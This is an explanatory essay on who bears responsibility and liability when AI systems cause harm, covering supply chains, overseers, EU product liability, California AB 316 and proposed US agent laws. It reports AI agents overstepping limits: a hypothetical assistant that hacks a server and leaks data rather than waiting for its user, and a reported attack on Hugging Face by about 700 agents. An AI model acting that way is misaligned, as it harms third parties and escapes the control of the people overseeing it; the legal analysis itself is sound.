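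Assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how it was made and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows enough about both, and that risk management is therefore arguably the wrong approach to such chains. That seems too pessimistic for Tomasz's case. One person at the integrator could have prevented the mistake by forwarding an email, without understanding the whole chain, and the city could have required this in the contract. A small customer of a very large provider might not be able to add such a requirement, though, since providers often offer standard terms that the customer can only accept or refuse.

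Cobbe and colleagues also assign responsibility more selectively than Hilbert, who gives a duty of care to everyone in the "village" that raises an AI. They write that some companies supply only supporting services that make no meaningful difference to the outcome, and that the companies that do make a difference aren't equally responsible. In Tomasz's case, the company that hosts the city's dashboard would bear no responsibility.

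It is hard to say how common such complicated supply chains are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which others.

AI agents add more parties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community how responsibility should work when an agent causes harm. Their discussion paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), lists seven kinds of party:

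- developers of the underlying model
- providers of the tools an agent can use
- providers of platforms for building agents
- companies that build agents on those platforms
- organisations that deploy agents
- end users
- third parties whom an agent may affect

According to the paper, model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's basic capabilities and safety, but they know little about how people will use it. Parties closer to the user know more about the task but have less opportunity to change how the agent behaves. The paper suggests that different parties may therefore need different duties and may have to disclose more to one another. It also warns that if the allocation of risk is left to the market, the parties with the least bargaining power may end up with most of it.

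A senior official at Singapore's government technology agency retells a hypothetical case from the paper in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* A woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

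The official writes that each company in that story "controls a slice". If all of them took sensible precautions and nobody could have foreseen the hack, nobody neglected a duty. IMDA's group leaves open who should then bear the loss. But the precautions may not have been sensible, since someone could have made the agent stop and wait whenever it couldn't finish a task by ordinary means.

### Four duties and the records behind them

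IMDA's group distinguishes two difficulties in assigning blame. People may disagree about how to divide it even when all the facts are known, and often the facts are out of reach because finding them would cost too much, take too long or expose trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk, which makes it harder to trace a harm to a design choice. Good records can help a great deal in establishing the facts, though they can't resolve disagreements about fairness.

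| Party | What it chose | What it knew | What it could have changed | The duty that follows | The record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To let the program accept any wage figure | That changes in input data can upset a model, but not that the register had changed | The program, so that it stopped when many wages jumped at once | State what data the program expects and make it reject implausible data | Specification, test results, version history |
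| Integrator | To leave the connection as it was | That the register was switching to monthly pay | The connection, or at least whether the city heard about the notice | Pass on notices and retest before a change takes effect | The notice, any reply, dated tests |
| Agency managers | To let approvals take effect at once and to set the hourly target | That recommendations had tripled | The target, the timing, and whether the program kept running | Investigate sudden changes and suspend the program if necessary | Dashboard history, minutes, staffing figures |
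| Caseworker (Marta) | To approve the recommendation | That several claimants seemed to have had large pay rises in the same week | Tomasz's case, but not the program | Check what she has the time and access to check, and report odd patterns | What her screen showed, how long she had, any report she made |

The integrator has the weakest excuse, because it had a specific warning and an easy remedy. The managers had only a sign that something had changed, but they were the ones who could stop the program. Marta's duty depends on what she saw. One implausible wage might not have stood out, but if she saw five in a morning, she should have told someone.

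The records could change this verdict. If the integrator's files contain a message asking the city for permission to update the connection, and a manager's reply that it can wait until after the holidays, most of the blame would move to the manager. Or suppose Marta reported the odd wages on Monday and the city stopped Tomasz's payments on Thursday. She would have done her duty, and the investigators would need to know who read her report. Each party should keep its own copy of such messages, since a party with the only copy may be tempted to destroy it.

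### What the city could set up

The people given these duties must be able to carry them out. The city could name an owner for the program, with a deputy, and let her suspend it without asking anyone. It could also make the program pause automatically if its recommendations reached twice the normal 40 a day. The program would then have paused at 80, before the total reached 130. Payments should continue during a pause so that it doesn't harm claimants. The owner needs the power to act before a failure as well as the duty to explain it afterwards, because without that power she would also be a liability sponge, though a more senior one.

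The first approval log in Marta's story recorded little more than her name. A useful log would also record the data the program received, the version that was running, what the caseworker saw, how long she had, and what happened to any objection. But keeping records for accountability also changes oversight itself, an effect that *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines through a survey of organisations that use algorithms in areas such as hiring and purchasing. For example, the city might start a log to protect claimants and end up using it to identify slow caseworkers.

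Incident reports let the city notice patterns that no single caseworker can see. If 20 caseworkers each see three strange pay rises, none of them has much evidence, but someone who reads all 60 reports can see a pattern. Managers shouldn't set a target for fewer reports, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting. Under Singapore's separate governance framework for AI agents, organisations should train people who work with agents on how the agents commonly fail and tell users how to escalate a problem, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

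Workload limits matter most when something goes wrong. If recommendations rise from 40 to 130 a day and the staff stays the same, each case gets less than a third of the usual time, just when more of the recommendations are wrong. The city could decide how long a proper check takes and let the extra cases wait while payments continue.

Finally, caseworkers need to be able to object without being penalized. The city could keep a caseworker's rejection rate out of her appraisal, send her objections to someone other than her manager, and require an answer within a day. Lena would also have needed a rule that a payment continues until someone answers the objection, because her reject button didn't keep the payment going.

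The city will also need to retire the program one day, a stage that Hilbert's layers don't cover separately. Someone has to keep the logs for as long as claimants can appeal, and find out where the program's results have gone. If the housing office copied a note that Tomasz had failed to declare his income, switching the program off won't delete that copy.

Neither Porter and colleagues nor Hilbert tested whether their frameworks prevent harm. Hilbert points out that the United States went from dozens of aircraft hijackings a year to almost none after it made passenger screening compulsory in 1973. That example is encouraging, but enforcing a specific duty isn't much like dividing duties among several software companies.

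When Uber's supervisors looked at in-car footage of its test drivers, they found drivers using their phones, but they rarely looked.

Hospitals have tested limits on working hours. In a 2004 trial in intensive care, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors made over a third more serious errors on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on a schedule with shorter ones. But in a larger trial in 2020, doctors made more errors on the schedule without long shifts. On that schedule they also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for that. Caring for patients isn't the same as reviewing a program's output, but the trials suggest that it won't help for the city to send Marta home earlier if she has to get through more files per hour.

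### Does shared responsibility become nobody's?

If the city gives four parties duties, each may blame the others when something goes wrong. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this "accountability fragmentation". Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks arise only when their products interact. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, takes Cobbe and colleagues to show that people often can't legitimately hold any single entity accountable for an algorithm's conclusion.

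But even when there is no single responsible party, several parties can still be responsible. The integrator could have saved Tomasz's payments by adapting the connection, and the managers could have saved them by suspending the program. Neither failure makes the other less serious. Baum and colleagues argued similarly that a provider and an overseer can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

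The objection may seem stronger than it is because people think of blame as if it were money. If Tomasz is owed €2,000 in compensation, every euro the integrator pays is a euro the city doesn't have to. But blaming the integrator, or giving it duties, doesn't reduce the city's own blame or duties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, and says this isn't meant to reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system.

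A lot depends on how the city words the duties. If the contract requires all parties to "ensure data quality", each can assume that the others are doing it, as the two overseers in the hiring example by Gaube and colleagues might have done. Suppose it instead requires the integrator to rerun 200 known cases before any change of format, and the city's owner to investigate within a day if recommendations double. An investigator can then check whether each carried out its duty without first deciding how much the other was to blame.

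Even well-worded duties will miss something, because nobody can list every way a system may fail. The city could reasonably be responsible for whatever no one else has agreed to do, since it chose to use the program and can stop using it. Overlapping checks can also make people careless if each party relies on the next to catch a mistake. The city could test for that by sending a batch of monthly wages through a copy of the system and seeing who notices the mistake.

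The objection is most convincing from Tomasz's position. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a description of algorithmic accountability as a "networked account", in which several actors have to explain and justify what they did. That may suit a council inquiry with a year to finish, but Tomasz has rent to pay, and he shouldn't have to find out which of four organisations misread his wages before anyone will help him. The city stopped his payments, so it should restore them and tell him what went wrong, then raise the email with its integrator.

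## Which liability rules would take the cost off the overseer?

After Tomasz's city compensates him, it still has to settle with the other parties how to divide the cost, and in some legal systems it could try to recover part of it from Marta. How much an overseer pays depends on the liability rule. But a rule can spare her by leaving the victim with nothing or by removing everyone's reason to prevent the next accident, so we also need to ask whether each rule compensates victims and encourages prevention.

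| Rule | Who pays? | What must the victim prove? | Who has reason to prevent harm? | Who may get nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who was careless, including the overseer | A duty, a breach, and harm that the breach caused | Everyone a court might find careless | Victims who can't prove carelessness, or whose defendant has no money |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | An employee's wrong in the course of work | The employer, which sets workload and training | Victims when no employee did anything wrong |
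| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | A defect, damage, and a link between them | The manufacturer | Victims of a product that wasn't defective, or of an excluded kind of loss |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | Usually that the insured party is liable | The insured, if safer companies pay lower premiums | Victims whose loss exceeds or falls outside the policy |

Vicarious liability depends on an employee's fault, so if Priya had checked a decision properly, a claimant harmed by it would have to show that the city itself was negligent. Insurance supplements the other rules, because a policy normally pays only when one of them makes the insured party liable.

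### Dividing a loss of €1,000,000

Suppose a delivery robot hits a woman called Rosa. A court puts her loss at €1,000,000 and assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the remote overseer, 30 per cent to the deployer that employs him, and 60 per cent to the developer. The table shows what each would pay after any claims against one another.

| Arrangement | Overseer | Deployer | Developer | Rosa goes without |
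|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | €100,000 | €300,000 | €600,000 | €0 |
| Each pays only its share, but the developer can't pay | €100,000 | €300,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
| The deployer is liable for the whole, and the developer can't pay | €100,000 | €900,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The employer covers its employee | €0 | €400,000 | €600,000 | €0 |
| The deployer indemnifies the developer | €100,000 | €900,000 | €0 | €0 |
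| The employer covers its employee and indemnifies the developer | €0 | €1,000,000 | €0 | €0 |

In the second row, Rosa bears the loss from the developer's bankruptcy. A court could instead divide the developer's unpaid €600,000 between the overseer and the deployer in proportion to their fault, but the overseer would then owe €250,000 in total and the deployer €750,000.

If the deployer is jointly liable for Rosa's whole loss, she can collect the full €1,000,000 from it. The deployer then tries to recover €600,000 from the developer and €100,000 from the overseer, and bears the risk that they can't pay. If the overseer were jointly liable too and both companies became insolvent, he could owe the full €1,000,000 even though he was only a tenth at fault.

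An overseer pays nothing if his employer covers the damages and can't recover them from him. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), however, the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover from a lorry driver the damages it had paid for his careless driving. British insurers later agreed not to use that right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. California's Labor Code goes further and requires employers to indemnify employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs.

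The indemnity in the last two rows doesn't bind outsiders, so Rosa can still sue the developer for its share. If the deployer goes bankrupt, the developer still owes Rosa her €600,000 but can't recover it from the deployer. The providers' terms that make customers responsible for checking outputs don't bind outsiders either. According to a guide to agent liability on Mondaq, courts may also look closely at a disclaimer from a company that in practice controlled the agent.

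An indemnity also changes who has reason to make the robot safer. Suppose the developer could spend €150,000 on a better sensor that would cut the chance of the accident from 50 to 10 per cent, reducing the expected loss by €400,000. A developer that bears 60 per cent of the loss would save €240,000, so the sensor is worth buying. If the deployer has promised to cover the developer's share, the developer saves nothing. The deployer could pay for the sensor itself and still save money, but only if it knows that the sensor exists and would help.

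The overseer is best protected when the employer covers the overseer's liability and has no right to recover the money from them. To keep the developer careful too, either the law must stop it from passing its whole share of the liability to the deployer, or the deployer must know enough to demand a safer robot.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has chosen stricter liability for developers. *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), the text of Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether installed on a device or used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It doesn't cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

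A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can't make a dangerous product safe just by adding warnings. They must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine user losing concentration, an example given in the directive's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles). That would help Rosa if the robot was safe only with an overseer who never looked away.

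Rosa wouldn't have to show that anyone at the developer was careless, but she would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in stages:

1. If Rosa presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if Rosa shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing log that the law requires can count as such a breach.
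3. If the robot was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because Rosa would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer can't reduce what it owes Rosa by pointing to the overseer's lapse, because another person's part in causing the damage doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim. In the example, it would owe her the full €1,000,000. But the directive doesn't change national rules on contribution, so the developer might afterwards try to recover money from the deployer, or even the overseer. Strict liability therefore takes the overseer out of Rosa's case, but he may still have to pay something later.

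The recitals also address the kind of machine that worried Matthias. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. It can't escape liability by saying that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software it still controlled. The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product, though countries can restrict this defence. Developers of learning systems will probably rely on it, and courts will have to decide how it fits with the rule about unexpected behaviour.

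### The losses it leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy aren't enough on their own for a claim. In examples from Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, the rules cover an injury from a faulty self-driving car but not bad career advice from a language model.

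So the directive would do little for most people in Marta's city. Tomasz and Ines lost money. If Ines could show that the stopped payments had made her ill, she might have a claim for the illness, but she would still have to prove that the program lacked the safety people can expect. Otherwise she would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation, and Marta's name would still be on the approval.

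A victim may also find nobody who can pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Countries may set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable companies are bankrupt, but they don't have to.

### Which countries are ready?

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. An update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. A program Marta's city bought in 2025 could come under the new rules if it keeps learning and its risks change enough.

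National parliaments have to put the directive into their own law by the same date, and many are behind. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that, about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

The Bundestag passed Germany's new product liability law in October, according to the SPD parliamentary group's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirmed on 1 December that the law would apply from 9 December. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

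A directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until a country writes it into national law. In a country that is late in doing so, Rosa would probably have to rely on the old rules, which a court might interpret in light of the new ones, or try to claim damages from the state. The national laws may also differ more than the EU intended. Eversheds Sutherland noted that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes it easier for victims to benefit from the presumption.

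In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that proposes treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the final report, so the problem Lawton and colleagues described for doctors will last at least until then. Northern Ireland must follow the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had made no significant progress towards implementing it by September.

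### Why the EU dropped its other proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. It could have helped people like Ines, whose losses the product rules exclude, sue the vendor or the city.

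The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025 and links it to a wider rethink about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Both explanations are plausible, since governments worried about over-regulation are less likely to agree on a new liability law. National law still governs fault-based claims, and the victim usually has to prove who did what inside an organisation she can't see into.

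### Can a company blame the machine?

California's AB 316 addresses a narrower problem. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted from FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The legislature acted before any defendant was known to have won with this defence, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), which cites Air Canada's chatbot case as an attempt. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate then amended the bill to protect other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

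That amendment was fair, but it limits how much the act helps overseers. A company that can no longer blame the machine can still blame its reviewer. The act also doesn't create strict liability, as a law firm's commentary on Mondaq points out, so the victim must still prove a claim under some other rule. The reviewer can still make her best argument, that the developer or her employer was more at fault than she was.

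### When no human approved the act

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which no reviewer had signed off on. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

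Hacking laws are a poor fit for such a case. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that these laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when a company didn't know what its agents were doing. The nonprofit LASST has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

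Negligence fits more naturally, because a court would look at decisions people made before and during the test. A panel covered in Keith's *Panel* (2026) asked whether OpenAI had isolated the agents well enough, monitored them, and reacted quickly once it knew. If an engineer had set up the isolation badly, her employer would normally be vicariously liable.

It is harder to say whether the company should answer for its agents as it does for its employees. An employer can sometimes avoid vicarious liability if the employee was on a "frolic" of his own, unrelated to the job. Dickinson Wright thinks that argument won't work for software, because the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a program as its user's instrument rather than as an agent. According to the guide on Mondaq, courts will probably ask instead whether the deployer authorised what the AI did, through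 its instructions, its settings or its past tolerance. Used alone, that test could favour careless companies, since one that gave its agents vague instructions could say it never authorised a break-in.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the federal hacking law to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent which recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer that didn't put reasonable safeguards in place would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

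The bill would solve part of the intent problem, because prosecutors could rely on what the developer knew about its agent's abilities instead of proving that the developer intended a break-in. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that Hawley wrote that users who deploy agents recklessly should be liable too. An employee who starts an agent on her manager's orders could count as a user and be wrongly exposed to liability, unless the bill makes clear that the operator is the organisation.

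The bill was still a proposal as of 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill, and so is the AI LEAD Act. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

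### Phantom agents and medieval dogs

Two academic proposals are meant to connect an agent's acts to people without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Daniel Gervais and John Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because they affect people's legal rights but can't be responsible themselves. According to commentary on Mondaq, they separate status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and governance (liability rules, regulation and insurance). Courts attribute employees' knowledge to a company, even though the company has no mind, and Gervais and Nay would likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users.

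They propose five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where it was used, and whether the users were vulnerable

The Hugging Face agents would score highly on at least the first two factors. But the factors mostly describe the machine and its setting, so they are more useful for establishing that somebody should answer for an act than for identifying who should. A court that used them without also asking who had control could attribute the act to the user closest to it.

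Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain start with the owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their scheme, which borrows from medieval English animal law and sorts systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They class a city's advice chatbot as a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal with an owner, and a program that ranks emergency patients as a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed is a fox. A dangerous system with no identifiable owner is a wolf, and they want regulation to keep such systems away from anything they could damage.

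Weinstock suggests that agents carry digital "collars" recording their owner and permissions. The effect on an overseer depends largely on who is named as the owner. If the collar names the deployer, she is like an employee walking her employer's dog. If it names the employee who launched the agent, it works much like Marta's approval log.

The magazine mentions the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so this looks more like an escaped dog than a wolf. That is a reason to keep the wolf category small. For agents nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests a legal status like a corporation's, backed by insurance pools or compensation funds. Gervais and Nay call personhood for AI "a blunt instrument". They have the better argument where a human or company can be found, because an AI "corporation" with no assets could shield its makers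 and leave the victim unpaid. If nobody can be found, a fund may be the only source of money.

### Can insurers price the risk?

The panel Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damages from an accident exceed it. The insurance also covers others who may be liable, such as suppliers, so a victim's compensation doesn't depend on finding the right defendant. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs.

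The panel heard that AI is harder to insure because it changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a €1,000,000 loss in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten and will very rarely see more than 20. If the companies all run the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average yearly cost is the same, but the claims could bankrupt the second insurer. A government could cover the largest losses, though taxpayers would then bear a risk that developers created.

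### Would stricter liability do more harm than good?

Industry mainly objects that strict liability will slow innovation. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry said that Germany's draft law went further than the EU required and protected trade secrets too weakly. He warned that this could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a place to do business (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026).

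He may be right about prices. But if developers don't pay for the accidents their defective products cause, victims, employers or overseers do, so a low price can leave out that cost. Uncertainty also discourages companies. In a survey by the trade association Bitkom, cited by Computer Weekly, 53 per cent of German companies named legal hurdles and unclear rules as an obstacle to using AI, more than named any other obstacle. Clear but strict rules would address the lack of clarity but not the legal hurdles.

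Overseers may also be less careful if they never pay for failures. There is some evidence for this. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that American states' no-fault accident laws led to more traffic deaths. But drivers choose how fast to drive, while a reviewer with 72 seconds a case has little room to be more careful. An overseer who couldn't raise €100,000 isn't much more frightened by a bill for €1,000,000, and even one who pays nothing can still lose her job. The law could also protect overseers only partly. German labour courts generally make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness, part of the loss for ordinary carelessness, and usually all of it for gross negligence. Under such a rule, Priya would pay nothing, but Owen might pay something because he approved a file without opening it.

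The deployer could also grow careless if the developer pays for everything. That is a good reason to let the developer recover the deployer's 30 per cent, as long as the deployer can't then deduct it from the overseer's wages.

Over-deterrence, which is different from slower innovation, happens when liability makes companies withhold something that would do more good than harm. Suppose a hospital tool prevents ten deaths a year and causes one. If the developer had to pay for that death whatever the circumstances, it might withdraw the tool and leave patients worse off. The EU's rules reduce this risk because the developer pays only if the tool was defective, and the existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect. But if the tool wasn't defective and nobody was negligent, the dead patient's family may get nothing. The German consumer federation told the same hearing that lawmakers should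 set up a compensation fund, without state money, if such cases turn out to need one. Such a fund could pay the family without blaming the doctor who followed the tool's advice.

Criminal penalties carry the greatest risk of over-deterrence, because a company can't insure its executives against prison. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison under his bill, while Keith's panel warned against assuming criminal intent whenever an agent breaks the law. The bill's sponsors can reply that it requires recklessness, or a failure to take reasonable safeguards against a known ability. But "had reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge, and a cautious engineer might refuse to test whether an agent can hack if a positive result could later be used against her.
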